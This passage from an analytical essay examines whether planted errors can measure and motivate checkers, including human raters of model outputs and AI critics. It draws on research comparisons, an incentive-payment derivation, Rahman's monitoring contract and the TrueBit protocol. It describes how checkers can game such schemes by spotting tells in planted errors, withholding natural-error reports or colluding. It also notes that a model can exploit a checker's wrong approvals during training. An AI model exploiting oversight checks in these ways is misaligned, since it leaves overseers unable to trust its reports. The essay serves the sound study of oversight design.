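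He and colleagues also tried BugLab, an earlier system that trains a program to choose where to inject bugs while the detector learns to find them. A detector trained on BugLab's choices found 51% of the natural wrong-variable bugs, compared with 36% for the same kind of detector trained on random injections. Precision was about 1% in both cases. For wrong operators, adding the second phase with natural bugs brought the BugLab version to 52% precision and 32% recall, compared with 45% precision and 12% recall for the version that started from random injections.

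### Three meanings of transfer

People who say that transfer "works" may mean that the same checkers rank highest on planted and natural errors, that recall is equal on both, or that training on planted errors improves the detection of natural ones.

Suppose checker A finds 90% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones, while checker B finds 60% and 30%. A is better on both, so an employer who chose between them based on planted errors alone would choose correctly. But each checker finds natural errors at only half the rate it finds planted ones, so Mills's method would give half the true number of natural errors.

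Neither comparison shows whether planted errors would be good training material. Testing that would require comparing a checker trained on planted errors with a similar one that was not. The results from He and colleagues are evidence against the idea that detectors find the same share of injected and natural bugs, but they support training on injected bugs as a first step towards finding natural ones.

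### The same checkers tend to rank highest

Much of the evidence that artificial faults can stand in for real ones comes from mutation testing, a method for judging the tests programmers write for their software. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a different operator or a deleted statement. A set of tests scores well if it detects many of the mutants.

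*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. Of these, 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests that exposed the fault also detected additional mutants. About another 10% would have needed stronger or additional kinds of mutation. For the remaining 17%, no suitable kind of mutation existed, often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm or written code that should not have been there.

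Test suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real fault, even when they ran the same amount of code. This supports using mutants to rank test suites, but a suite that detects 80% of mutants may not detect 80% of real faults, and the ranking could be wrong for tests aimed mainly at faulty algorithms.

For AI checkers, the best material for comparing rankings comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, a group of datasets with errors that experts had reviewed. Some of the errors were planted and some natural:

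- **Modified TheoremQA (planted).** GPT-4 corrupted 95 expert solutions to problems in mathematics and related subjects. The researchers reviewed every result and revised those that needed it.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus (planted).** GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to difficult science questions. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, edited or rewrote 165 of the 198 drafts to make the errors subtler.
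- **Python650 (planted).** GPT-4 put subtle bugs into people's solutions to programming problems. The researchers confirmed each bug with tests, kept those that GPT-4 later failed to notice, and had two programmers check every program.
- **Adversarial MedQA (natural).** GPT-4 answered medical exam questions chosen so that 80% of its answers were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer, and the researchers used only the 222 questions (out of 319) on which at least one of them agreed with the official answer.
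- **CELS (natural).** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to questions about surgery, US law and the invented language Lojban. At least two experts reviewed each sentence, and the researchers excluded sentences on which they disagreed.

The errors in CELS are natural in the sense that nobody chose them, though half of the arguments had to defend a wrong answer. In another part of Python650, models assess arguments about the programs. This part mixes GPT-4's own misjudgements with arguments GPT-4 was instructed to write, so it belongs to neither group.

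Recchia and colleagues did not set out to compare planted errors with natural ones, but their scores make a rough comparison possible. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions or sentences for which each model described the same error as the experts:

| Dataset | Errors | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Planted | 74.7 | 64.2 | 57.9 | 52.2 | 48.4 |
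| GPQA | Planted | 61.8 | 65.4 | 53.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| MedQA | Natural | 66.2 | 54.4 | 36.2 | 30.2 | 5.0 |
| CELS Surgery | Natural | 81.9 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 44.9 |
| CELS Lojban | Natural | 71.5 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 35.0 |
| CELS Law | Natural | 45.9 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 53.6 | 34.7 |

The five models rank in the same order on the planted errors in TheoremQA as on the natural errors in medicine, surgery and Lojban. On GPQA only the top two change places, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. The exception is law, where o3-mini falls to fourth place, but there were only ten legal questions and its 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 65%.

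This is good evidence that planted errors can separate strong checkers from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that they can separate checkers of similar ability, because the five models differ so much in general ability that almost any hard test might rank them in this order. A Claude model also judged whether each description matched the experts', which may have favoured the other Claude models.

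The conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), added newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Recchia and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 ranked in the opposite order on coding and on scientific reasoning. A model's ranking can therefore depend on the subject as well as on whether the errors are planted.

How an inserter selects errors may also matter. In Python650, where models only had to say whether a program worked, GPT-4o flagged 58% of the planted bugs and Llama 64%, the reverse of their order in the table. The researchers had kept only bugs that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4o may have missed some for the same reasons.

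The repair rates in *BugPilot* suggest the same conclusion as FindTheFlaws. Sonwane and colleagues tested three models on four collections of bugs: those from human edits, those planted by earlier software, and the deliberate and accidental bugs made by their own agent. GPT-5 had the highest repair rate in all four, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, though this ranking is for repair rather than detection. The rates were 69%, 64% and 33% on human edits, and 78%, 66% and 29% on the earlier planted bugs. Across the four collections, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 5 to 13 percentage points.

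### Recall is often unequal, in either direction

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how easily tests detected mutants, real faults and faults planted by hand. The mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults, while the hand-planted ones were harder. This is unusually direct support for equal recall on mutants and real faults, but all the real faults came from one program, written for the European Space Agency. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT had a similar result for hand-planted faults: bugs planted by contractors were harder to find than natural bugs that people had already noticed.

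Research on fuzzers found a gap in the opposite direction. A fuzzer looks for security flaws by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues described a way to plant thousands of memory errors in a program automatically. Each error occurs only when certain bytes of the input contain a particular value, so the planted errors share a recognisable structure that natural ones may not have.

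In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted errors, using more than 80 years of processor time. No fuzzer found any of the 50 known natural bugs that the programs also contained. The planted errors tended to lie much closer to the parts of a program that fuzzers reach easily. Newer planting methods had made these errors harder to find, but they were still easier to find than the natural bugs. The fuzzers therefore had lower recall on natural bugs than on planted ones. The study can't show whether fuzzers that find more planted errors also find more natural bugs, because all eight found no natural bugs.

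Planted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones, so an employer can't apply a standard correction to recall. The correction depends on who planted the errors, how they did it, and which natural errors the employer cares about.

FindTheFlaws doesn't establish whether language models also detect planted errors better than natural ones. Llama identified 48% of the planted errors in TheoremQA and only 5% of the natural ones in MedQA, but the two datasets cover different subjects, and the MedQA questions were chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. o3-mini's scores on planted errors fall within the range of its scores on natural ones.

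The scores also depend on what counts as a catch. On GPQA, o3-mini called 96% of the flawed solutions flawed but correctly described the planted error in only 62%, so recall based on its verdicts alone would overstate how many errors it found. It also called 45% of the sound solutions flawed.

In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), four models had to name the exact faulty lines in Java programs. All four did far worse on Defects4J, which contains bugs from real projects, than on HumanEval-Java, which consists of short exercises with planted bugs. Without a bug report, the best model succeeded on only 5.8% of the Defects4J cases, even with ten attempts. The programs in Defects4J are also much larger, so the difference can't be attributed to the bugs alone. He et al. avoided this problem by first replacing planted bugs with real ones and then adding correct code.

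Making planted errors look natural might close the gap. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people experienced in Python tried to tell bugs made by a language model from real ones, given the faulty code, the fix and the error log. They were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They recognised 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the artificial ones, partly because they answered "real" more often than "artificial".

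The result suggests that the artificial bugs had few signs of being artificial that people could notice. It doesn't show that artificial and natural bugs are equally easy to find, because the participants saw where each bug was. The bugs that He and colleagues injected also had the same form as natural ones, yet their detector missed far more of the natural ones.

Sometimes researchers can't compare results on injected and natural errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested, mainly with injected errors, how models check batches of an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. The researchers tried to repeat the test with natural errors from records of earlier agents, but those agents had chosen each action after seeing the result of the one before. When the checker received three or more of these actions as a batch, it declared between 83% and 100% of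 the batches impossible to judge, because later actions depended on results it could not see. A convincing test would need errors that agents made while planning, before they took any action.

### Training on planted errors helps only some checkers

CriticGPT became better at finding natural bugs after training on planted ones, and the Self-Play Critic became more accurate on natural errors in mathematics. The clearest recent failure involves the three small models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. A program planted errors in their training solutions, for instance by carrying a digit wrongly, which turned a sum of 96,252 into 106,252.

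The researchers tested each model by cutting a solution off just after its first wrong step and letting the model continue. Some wrong steps were planted, and others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The model passed the recognition test if it immediately declared a mistake.

On sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while the Qwen model recognised all the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones. But the Qwen model corrected only 40% of the natural multiplication errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones, and when it failed it sometimes repeated the wrong step.

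The researchers checked the obvious explanation, that the planted errors were of the wrong kind, and found evidence against it. They took 100 multiplications in which each model had made a natural error and had the program generate 10,000 planted errors at the same point. At least 95% of the natural errors matched a planted error digit for digit.

Training data can therefore contain nearly all of a model's natural errors and still not teach the model to notice them. The researchers concluded that natural errors depend on their context. A likely reason is that the program plants many errors where the model would have been right, so those errors surprise the model. The model makes its own errors where it finds the wrong answer plausible, and it will probably find that answer plausible again when it checks.

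If so, the failure may be less severe for a critic based on a different model, which may not rate the same wrong answers as plausible. The three models were also tiny by current standards, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They learned by imitating corrections, whereas CriticGPT and the Self-Play Critic learned from rewards.

Natural errors also change as the model that makes them is trained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning, found that a checker's mistakes shift as the model improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy later. Wrong approvals do the most damage when the model can find and repeat the errors that get approved. They can make the model's progress stall or collapse, whereas random checker mistakes mostly just slow learning. The survey recommends measuring a checker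 on the current model's own outputs and deliberately searching for errors that it accepts. A developer training a critic on planted errors would therefore need to collect new natural errors throughout training, including some that the critic has missed.

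## How large the reward must be, and when it fails

The payment for catching a planted error must make careful reading worth more to the rater than the lazy alternatives. A short calculation gives the minimum payment and shows several ways the scheme can fail.

### The payment rule

Suppose an employer pays a rater item by item, where an item might be one function written by a model. The calculation needs six quantities:

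- *c*, the cost to the rater of reading an item carefully
- *s*, the seeding rate
- *d*, a careful rater's recall on planted errors
- *f*, the share of items without a planted error on which a careful rater raises a false alarm
- *B*, the catch payment
- *F*, the fine for a false alarm.

Assume for now that the output has no natural errors, so every report outside the employer's record is false. A careful rater then earns, on average per item,

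s × d × B − (1 − s) × f × F − c

A rater who never reports anything earns zero. One who flags every item without reading it earns

s × B − (1 − s) × F

The last formula assumes that a flag alone counts as a catch. If raters must also say what is wrong, flagging everything takes more work and succeeds less often.

Suppose reading an item carefully costs $10, or twenty minutes at $30 an hour. One item in ten has a planted error, and a careful rater finds 60% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other items. With no fine for false alarms, the payment for each planted error caught must be at least $167 to cover the cost of reading. But at that payment, a rater who flags everything earns about $17 per item without reading anything. Raising the payment doesn't help, because this rater collects it for every planted error, while a careful rater collects it for only 60% of them.

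With a catch payment of $190 and a fine of $25, careful reading earns the rater $11.40 in catch payments, which leaves 28 cents after $10 of effort and about $1.12 in fines. Flagging everything earns $19 but costs $22.50 in fines, a loss of $3.50. At this catch payment, the fine must be between about $20.60 and $31.10. Below that range, flagging everything pays better than careful reading, and above it, careful reading loses money.

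The smallest amounts that make careful reading at least as good as both alternatives are

B = c / (s × (d − f)) and F = c / ((1 − s) × (d − f))

In the example these are $182 and $20.20. At these amounts, all three strategies earn zero, so the employer should pay and fine slightly more. The difference d − f is how much more often a careful rater reports an error when there is a planted one than when there isn't. If the difference is zero, no payment can make careful reading worthwhile.

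Raters can also skim. Suppose skimming costs $2 of effort, finds 20% of the planted errors and raises as many false alarms as careful reading. At the amounts above, skimming earns about 68 cents, more than careful reading does. Careful reading takes another $8 of effort, and the catch payment must be at least $200 to make that worthwhile. Liu and colleagues' study of hidden questions assumes that each further improvement in a worker's effort costs more than the last, which makes skimming tempting.

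Few employers can collect a fine from someone who hasn't earned anything yet. They could instead pay $25 whenever the rater reports no error on an item that has no planted error, and withhold it after a false alarm. This raises the rater's average earnings by $22.50 per item, whatever strategy the rater uses. As Rahman points out, adding a constant to the payments doesn't change anyone's incentives. But careful checking now costs the employer about $32.78 per item instead of $10.28, and a rater who does nothing earns $22.50.

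### What a tell does to the sums

Suppose the planted errors have a recognizable feature, and a scan for it costs the rater $1 and reveals 80% of them. At a catch payment of $190, the scan earns $14.20 per item, about fifty times as much as careful reading. Also reading the items that the scan didn't flag would cost $9.20 per item on average and bring in only $2.28 in further catch payments, less $1.12 in fines, so the rater stops reading carefully.

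The employer's records would look better. Recall on planted errors would rise from 60% to 80%, and false alarms would disappear. The rater would no longer find any natural errors, but the records don't include those.

A higher payment can make it worthwhile to read the remaining items. This table gives the amount needed, with the fine still at $25 and the rater still finding 60% of the planted errors that the scan misses:

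| Planted errors that the scan reveals | Catch payment needed | Earnings per item from the scan alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $228 | $4 |
| 50% | $354 | $17 |
| 80% | $860 | $68 |
| 95% | $3,392 | $321 |

When planted errors have a strong tell, most of the reward money goes to workers for scanning, so removing the tell is likely to be cheaper than raising the reward. A moderate increase protects against weak tells. At a catch payment of $190, workers stop reading carefully if a scan reveals 7% of the planted errors. At $250, the scan would have to reveal 28%, and the employer would pay only $3.60 more per item. Workers on crowd-work platforms do find such clues, so some margin is worth paying for.

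### Errors that nobody planted

If the employer fines every report of an error that isn't in its record of planted errors, raters are also fined for reporting natural errors. Suppose 30% of the items without a planted error contain a natural one, and a careful rater finds 60% of these. The additional fines then average about $4 per item, and the careful rater now loses nearly $4 per item overall.

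A rater who reads anyway has a reason to keep quiet about some of the errors. Reporting an error pays only if

chance that it is planted > F / (B + F)

With the amounts in the example, the chance must exceed about 12%. A rater who can't tell planted errors from natural ones will usually report both. But if the inserter only changes numbers, a rater who notices the missing lower limit in the library function can guess that the model made that error and save $25 by not reporting it, so the employer loses the kind of report the scheme was meant to produce.

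If the employer neither pays nor fines for unlisted reports, raters have no reason to withhold natural errors, but they can again flag everything without penalty. The employer needs a judge to separate natural errors from false alarms. In 100 items, the careful rater makes about 21 unlisted reports, of which 16 are real. If the judge costs $30 per report, each confirmed natural error costs about $38. If only 3% of the items have a natural error, most unlisted reports are false alarms, and the cost per confirmed error rises to about $113.

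The employer could have the judge examine one unlisted report in five and charge five times the fine if that report is false. Raters would face the same fine on average, but some would lose $125 over an honest mistake. The employer would also have to act on the other four reports without knowing whether they were right.

Paying for confirmed natural errors gives some protection against tells. If these errors also earn $190, reading the items left over from the 80% scan is still worthwhile as long as at least 8% of the items without a planted error contain a natural one. This protection is weakest when natural errors are rare, which is also when an employer most needs planted errors.

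### Rare large rewards or frequent small ones

An employer can plant fewer errors and pay more for each. With the other figures unchanged, the smallest workable amounts are:

| Seeding rate | Catch payment | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $36 | $36 |
| 10% | $182 | $20 |
| 1% | $1,818 | $18 |
| 0.1% | $18,182 | $18 |

A careful rater earns an average of $10.91 per item in catch payments in every row. Rare planting can appeal to an employer because there are fewer errors to write and remove. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an employer inspects work with a tiny probability and, only if the inspection finds the work done, pays the worker's cost divided by that probability. In theory, this gives the employer the whole value of the work minus its cost. The paper dismisses the solution as trivial and of little practical use because it relies on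 workers accepting a tiny chance of being paid. It instead studies contracts in which the employer can withhold payment only from someone caught not doing the work.

Planting fewer errors makes a careful rater's pay more variable. Suppose a rater reads 200 items carefully, which takes $2,000 worth of effort. At a seeding rate of 10%, the chance of catching no planted errors is about four in a million. At 1%, 30% of careful raters would catch none and so earn no catch payment for weeks of work.

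Most people are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. A rater might, for example, pay $5 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100. The catch payments from 200 items average $2,182 whether the seeding rate is 10% or 1%, but under a standard model of risk aversion, this rater values them at about $2,005 at 10% and $1,008 at 1%. At 1%, the employer would have to pay far more for this rater to do the same work.

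Risk aversion is also the reason to test a rater more than once. Liu and colleagues note that one hidden question would be enough for a worker who didn't mind risk. In their model, the company pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the worker's answers to *n* hidden questions pass a test. If the worker's effort were fixed above the pass mark, the uncertainty about the bonus would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. But a worker who is almost sure to pass can save effort at little risk, so they work less until the result is uncertain again.

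Liu and colleagues prove that, if the company adjusts the test and the pay to keep effort at the level it wants, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions. To see 100 planted errors, a rater has to read 1,000 items if errors are planted in 10% of them, and 10,000 items if the rate is 1%.

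A project can afford more tests if each one costs less. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose asking workers to label some items twice and checking whether their answers match. This can expose people who choose between two answers at random. It wouldn't work by itself for error-finding, because a rater who always reports "no errors" is also consistent.

Experience, as well as risk aversion, affects how people respond to rare rewards. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, report that people make systematically different choices when they read about the odds and when they learn them from experience. People often give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. An offer of $1,818 for a rare catch might therefore motivate new raters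 well but lose its effect after they have read a few hundred items without finding an error. Frequent inspections with small fines also tend to deter rule-breaking better than rare inspections with large fines of the same average cost. These findings favour planting errors often and paying a moderate amount for each catch.

### Robinson and Friday

The deal between Ann and Bob is the simplest case of a general contract that Rahman worked out in a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review*. The paper's main example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 in effort, and monitoring costs Robinson $1. Robinson must monitor to learn whether Friday worked. Whether or not he monitors, he then reports to the owner, who sees neither of them.

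The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Robinson has to find out which by looking. Suppose the owner asks Friday to shirk one time in ten and asks Robinson to monitor half the time. When Robinson has instructions to monitor, Rahman's contract pays the following:

| Owner's request to Friday | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
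| Work | $1.11 to Robinson, $2 to Friday | nothing |
| Shirk | nothing | $10 to Robinson |

On days when Robinson has instructions to rest, neither man earns anything. Friday doesn't know which days those are, so if he works when asked, he has an even chance of earning $2. His expected earnings are therefore $1, the same as the value of the leisure he gives up.

If Robinson reports "worked" without looking, he earns $1.11 nine times in ten, or $1 on average. If he reports "shirked" without looking, he earns $10 one time in ten, which is also $1 on average. If he looks, he can always give the report that pays, and he earns $2 on average, less $1 for the effort. Looking is therefore as good as guessing, and slightly larger payments would make looking the better choice.

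With a seeding rate of 10%, a cost of $1, perfect recall and no false alarms, the payment rule above gives the same minimum amounts, a $10 catch payment and a $1.11 fine. Here the fine is the $1.11 that Robinson forgoes by wrongly reporting that Friday shirked.

The owner would most like Friday always to work and Robinson always to rest, since monitoring itself produces nothing. No contract can achieve exactly that, because if Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right report without looking, and then Friday could safely shirk. But the owner can come as close as he likes by raising the payments and ordering shirking and monitoring less often. Rahman calls an outcome that contracts can approach in this way "virtually enforceable".

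The less often the owner orders Friday to shirk, the more Robinson must be paid for reporting it. If Friday has orders to shirk one time in 1,000, Robinson must receive $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits, which also limit how rare the orders can be. In the rater example, an employer who can pay at most $1,000 per catch needs a seeding rate of at least 1.8%. TrueBit, a protocol for outsourced computation, also combines rare forced errors with large rewards.

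The method can work for all possible preferences of Robinson and Friday only if every departure from the outcome the owner wants is detectable through some pattern of behaviour, however rare. Rahman gives an example where this condition fails. Friday can play solitaire, which looks like work to Robinson and is more pleasant than work when Robinson is watching. No payment can then get Friday to work, because the owner would pay him the same for playing solitaire.

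Not all of Robinson's own lapses need to be detectable. Suppose he finds an easier way to monitor that, whatever Friday does, produces the same reports as proper monitoring would. It catches Friday's shirking just as well, so the owner has no reason to mind. Rahman's answer to the question in the paper's title is that nobody needs to monitor the monitor for lapses that don't affect the reports.

### Rahman's assumptions and a rater's work

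That answer depends on the staged shirking looking like the real thing. Cash missing from the till looks the same whether Ann or a thief took it, and Friday looks equally idle whether or not the owner told him to be, so any method that detects the staged lapse will also detect a real one. But a planted error can differ from a natural one in its place, its wording or its kind. A rater who relies on such a difference can report every planted error correctly and miss every natural one, and the employer won't be able to see this from the records. In Rahman's model, a shortcut is harmless if it leaves all the reports unchanged, but a rater's shortcut that leaves only the reports on planted errors unchanged can defeat the employer's purpose.

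Staged shirking reduces the owner's output, so Rahman suggests having Friday do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. In the model, this works if monitoring is a single act that reveals both the socks and the effort. In practice, Robinson could look at the socks without checking the effort. Similarly, an employer could plant an odd but harmless word in a model's answer and pay raters for reporting it. This would prove that they had looked at the text, but not that they had checked whether it was true.

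Rahman shows that slightly larger payments make the contract robust to small changes in what people believe or what the monitor can observe. The same kind of margin protects against subtle signs that an error was planted, but it can't make up for planted errors that look very different from natural ones.

The contract also keeps Friday honest. But a trained language model earns no wage and makes just as many errors whether or not the rater reads carefully, so the employer, unlike Ann, needs a judge.

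Robinson always learns the truth when he looks, but raters differ in skill. With a catch payment of $190 and a fine of $25, anyone whose recall is below about 59% loses money by reading carefully. These raters earn more by reporting "no errors" every time, even though some could have found half of the errors. The cost of checking also varies between items. If a short function costs $5 to check and a long one costs $20, and the rater's recall and false alarms are the same for both, the rater will read only the short ones. The employer can pay more for catches in long functions, but has to estimate the cost of reading them.

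To discourage collusion, Rahman modifies the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson for free what the owner asked him to do. With only two agents, this can't stop Robinson from buying the information, but Rahman argues that the owner can prevent collusion by adding a second worker. An employer of raters could instead have software plant the errors and let no employee see the record. Raters would then have nobody to bribe, although those who receive the same items could still compare notes.

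Raters must also trust the employer, who could save $190 by denying that an error was planted. Rahman's main model assumes that the owner keeps to the contract and that his secret instructions can be verified later. An employer could make such verification possible by giving an outsider a record of the planted errors before the raters start work.

Rahman also describes a version with a second worker, Saturday, in which Robinson pays the workers and the payments among the three always add up to zero. The owner then has no money at stake and no reason to lie. Similarly, an employer could divide a fixed sum for each batch among the raters according to their catches, always paying out the full amount, so that the employer would save nothing by denying a catch.

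## TrueBit: a protocol that forces errors so that checkers keep checking

Rahman's contract needs an owner who issues secret instructions and keeps his promises. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a related scheme with nobody in charge. The protocol, TrueBit, lets people pay strangers on the internet to run long computations. It occasionally makes the person running a computation submit a wrong answer, and pays a large reward to anyone who reports the error.

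### The verifier's dilemma

TrueBit runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum also stores programs, called smart contracts, that can hold money and pay it out. In 2017, every computer keeping the record had to repeat each contract's calculations to confirm the results. The computers' operators, called miners, competed to add the next batch of transactions. They earned money for adding a batch but nothing for checking other miners' batches. A miner who spent a long time checking fell behind in the competition, while one who skipped the check risked building on a batch that everyone else rejected. Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena called this the verifier's dilemma in a 2015 paper listed in Truebit's *Research*.

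The dilemma also arises when checkers earn money only by finding errors and the output is nearly always right. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* compares them to police officers who earn money only for solving crimes. If the police deter all crime, they earn nothing and quit.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the problem for optimistic rollups, a newer kind of system that processes transactions away from the main blockchain and accepts the results unless someone challenges them in time. In one of the paper's examples, the reward for catching a false result is 12 times the cost of a check, so checking is worthwhile only if more than one result in 12 is false. If fraud is rarer, checkers do better to stop, and then fraud becomes profitable again.

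Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected both a flat payment for each check and an ordinary bounty for each error, for the same reasons that neither suits raters. Instead, they combined a bounty with a guarantee that errors would occur, an idea they credit to Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir.

### One task, step by step

TrueBit relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Someone who publishes a hash commits to the data without revealing it. Suppose a customer offers $1 for a computation whose right answer is 42.

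1. Before taking any task, the solver (the person who will run the computation) chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. The customer announces the task and pays for it, and a lottery selects one solver.
3. The solver runs the computation and publishes two hashes, one of the right answer, 42, and one of a wrong answer, such as 17.
4. The solver combines the secret number with the hash of Ethereum's next batch of transactions, which nobody could have predicted. In about one task in a thousand, the result falls below a fixed threshold, and the solver must present the wrong answer. Otherwise, the solver must present the right one.
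5. Checkers run the computation themselves and compare their result with the solver's hash. Anyone who disagrees submits a challenge in concealed form.
6. After the deadline, the solver reveals the secret number, which shows whether the error was forced. If it was, the solver also reveals the right answer for the customer, and the challengers share a jackpot.

The solver earns no ordinary fee for a forced error but can challenge it and claim part of the jackpot. This also protects the customer, because at least one person always knows about the forced error and has a reason to report it.

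If someone challenges an answer that the solver presented as right, the two play a "verification game". The solver publishes hashes of the computation's state at, say, ten evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from their own. They repeat this within that tenth of the computation, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, six rounds isolate a single disputed step, which Ethereum's miners can check themselves. The loser forfeits a deposit, and if the solver loses, the customer gets a refund.

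### The size of the jackpot

Under the payment rule for raters, if a check costs $1 and one task in a thousand has a forced error, the checker must receive at least $1,000 from the jackpot.

Teutsch and Reitwießner give the minimum as fair pay for the task "times the forced error rate", which would be a tenth of a cent. They must have meant divided by the rate. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) states the relationship correctly, multiplying the task's complexity by the reciprocal of the rate.

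Customers finance the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5000% of the cost of the task. A customer with a $1 computation would pay another $5 to $50 to have it checked. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how much extra checkers would want for such irregular pay. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected to find the right rate by experiment. The tax goes into a common fund, and no jackpot can exceed a third of that fund.

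### Deposits and false identities

Someone could try to win jackpots by challenging every answer without checking any. In a thousand tasks, they would win one jackpot and lose 999 deposits. With a $1,000 jackpot, this strategy loses money if the deposit is more than about $1. TrueBit sets deposits above the average jackpot payout per task plus the cost of a verification game. These deposits also deter solvers from submitting nonsense and waiting for a forced error.

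Jackpots also grow in proportion to the task's difficulty. If they were all equal, checkers would neglect long computations in favor of short ones, just as raters paid the same for every error they catch would read only short functions.

Participants are anonymous, so one person can pose as several checkers and claim several shares of a jackpot. To prevent this, each additional challenger halves the total:

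total paid to k challengers = J / 2^(k − 1)

Here J is the full jackpot for the task. Suppose 100 other people have challenged an answer. A checker who adds a second identity raises their share from 1/101 to 2/102, nearly doubling it. The total payout must therefore fall by about half to make the second identity unprofitable.

With a full jackpot of $1,000, the payments are as follows:

| Challengers | Total paid | Paid to each |
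|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $500 | $250 |
| 3 | $250 | $83 |
| 5 | $62.50 | $12.50 |
| 10 | $1.95 | $0.20 |

Teutsch and Reitwießner instead give J / 2^(k − 1) as the amount each challenger receives in their step-by-step description of the protocol. A lone checker who posed as two people would then collect $500 twice and lose nothing, so the formula is probably a mistake. Each of them later co-wrote a paper that applies the halving to the total.

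Because of the halving, the jackpot must be much larger than in the simple calculation. The solver also claims a share, so a single outside checker is one of two challengers and receives a quarter of the jackpot. To pay this checker $1,000, the jackpot must be $4,000. In their security estimate, Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the tax supports six checkers per task. If all six and the solver challenge a forced error, each receives 1/448 of the jackpot, which must then be $448,000. The fund would have to hold more than $1.3 million to protect computations that cost $1 each. However, it would pay out only $7,000, which a 700% tax would cover.

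### Keeping forced errors secret

These incentives work only if nobody learns too early which tasks have forced errors. A customer who knew in advance could create tasks just to win jackpots, and a solver who knew could volunteer only for those tasks. Checkers who knew would ignore the other 999 tasks in every thousand, and any real errors in them would go unnoticed.

Combining two sources of randomness prevents this. The customer can't predict the next batch of transactions. The solver sees it only after committing to both answers, and the checkers don't know the solver's secret number until they have decided whether to challenge. The solver also has a financial reason to keep quiet, since every additional challenger reduces its share of the jackpot.

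A dishonest solver may have a better reason to publish the secret number early. Zack Lawrence pointed out that if the number shows that no error was forced, checkers expect no jackpot and may not run the computation, so the network could accept the solver's false answer. In response, Teutsch and Reitwießner added a reward for reporting such leaks. The person who reports one receives half of the solver's deposit, the protocol destroys the other half, and a new solver takes over.

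Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a related gap. A solver could commit to two wrong answers and wait for a forced error. Checkers would report the first answer and win the jackpot but would have no reason to examine the second, which the customer would receive as correct. In the revised protocol, checkers must say which of the two answers they dispute before they learn which one the solver has presented.

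Other participants' behaviour can also hint at a forced error. Checkers who saw a challenge could guess that there was one and join in without running anything. The original protocol therefore let checkers who found no error submit a decoy that looked like a challenge. TrueBit also forbids customers from hiring two solvers for the same task. If only one of them had a forced error, anyone could notice that the answers differed, challenge both and lose one deposit to win a jackpot.

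### Unpredictable pay

Even if the secret doesn't leak, an attacker can make checking unprofitable by threatening to submit 100 challenges to every forced error in a certain kind of task. Each additional challenge halves the jackpot, so honest checkers would receive almost nothing and might avoid those tasks. The attacker could then submit a false answer to one of those tasks. Teutsch and colleagues credit several people with versions of this attack.

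The 2017 paper recommends that checkers choose tasks at random, so that an attacker can't predict which answers they will examine. If an attacker controls one sixth of the checkers and the tax supports six per task, there are on average five honest checkers per task, and the chance that none of them examines a particular false answer is below 1%. But this assumes that checkers keep choosing at random even when they believe some tasks pay nothing.

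In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) proposed abandoning forced errors. They argued that participants could hardly predict whether checking would be profitable. A checker who examines 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of encountering no forced error, and the payment for finding one depends on how many others report it. Risk-averse checkers might form pools to share their winnings and then stop checking one another's work.

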